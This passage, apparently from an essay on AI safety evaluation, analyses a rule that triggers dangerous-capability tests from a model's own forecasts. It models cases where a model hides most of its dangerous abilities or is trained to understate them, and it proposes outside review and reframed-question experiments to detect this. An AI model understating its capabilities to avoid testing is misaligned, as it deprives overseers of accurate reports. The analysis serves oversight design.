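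When the test costs between 3.5 and 5.4, the rule gives up a possible saving by testing after a no. At a cost of 5, for example, a developer that skipped the test after every no would save about 0.8 on average if the model was honest. But suppose the model hides most of its dangerous abilities, answering yes in only 10% of the cases where it has crossed the threshold, while its false alarm rate stays at 45%. A no would then mean a 15% chance of a crossing, higher than before the question, and skipping the test would lose about 2.6 on average. Skipping the test after a no is therefore better on average only if the chance that the model behaves this way is below about 23%. Nobody can yet measure that chance well, so testing despite a no is a sensible default.

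Overconfidence makes the rule trigger more unnecessary tests. In the list of 100 abilities, the model would answer yes for about 46, of which it had only six. Testers who found nothing 87% of the time might stop taking the yes answers seriously. The problem could be much worse with a model like Gemini 3 Pro, whose forecasts on coding tasks averaged 99%. If every forecast above 50% led to a test, testers would have to test almost everything. They could instead start with the highest forecasts and continue until their budget runs out, but this doesn't help if nearly all the forecasts are the same.

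The rule also creates an incentive not to report dangerous abilities. Randomly testing abilities with low forecasts would reduce the system's incentive to answer no. But the developer can also avoid the delay by never asking the system or by training it to understate its dangerous abilities. To prevent that, someone other than the developer would have to fix the questions in advance, require answers to all of them and see the results.

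Outside reviewers could do part of that job. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models as a whole. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, to request such a review. A reviewer with a complete record of forecasts and results could see whether a model's forecasts fell after a training change while its performance stayed the same.

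For future capability, the rule would apply to the forecast chance that a successor crosses the threshold before safeguards could be ready. The developer would start preparing safeguards if that chance were high, and a low chance would again change nothing.

### A skill and a harm

The one-way rule is useful only if models give high forecasts for dangerous abilities that they have. Models overestimate their success on ordinary tasks, but they also describe their own conduct as less harmful than it is. Both tendencies could affect a model's forecast of whether it can write a working exploit, because this is a programming task and also something a well-behaved model is supposed to avoid. Either could be stronger, and no published study seems to have compared models' forecasts with their results on dangerous capabilities.

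Biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 saw something close to the first tendency. Anthropic reports that the model overstated what its designs could achieve and gave yields and doses that turned out to be guesses. It told users that practical obstacles would not matter, then readily revised its plans when challenged. These claims were about plans rather than the model's own chance of success, but they suggest that overconfidence can extend to dangerous subjects.

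However, most of this testing used an earlier version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have lowered the results. Anthropic suspects that the overstatement is worse in that version. The public version may refuse to answer the same question or deny having the ability. Whether the model overstates or understates its abilities could therefore depend on the version, and a regulator with access only to the public version might get a much lower forecast than the developer.

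The two tendencies could also cancel out. Suppose ordinary overconfidence raises a model's forecasts by 30 points and harmful-sounding questions lower them by the same amount. Its forecasts about dangerous tasks would then be right on average, even though it was badly calibrated on everything else. A tester who subtracted 30 points from those forecasts, having learned that correction from coding tasks, would seriously underestimate the model's ability to do dangerous tasks.

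Researchers could separate the tendencies by describing the same technical work in two ways. They could ask a model how likely it is to find a flaw in a program for the program's maintainers to fix, then ask in a new session how likely it is to find the same flaw for an attacker. Any difference between the forecasts would come from the description, and having the model attempt the task would show which forecast was closer. Researchers could also ask separately whether the model *could* find the flaw and whether it *would*, because a single question may mix ability with willingness. If forecasts were consistently lower for the attacker's version, developers would have to set a lower threshold for testing dangerous abilities than the record on ordinary tasks would suggest.
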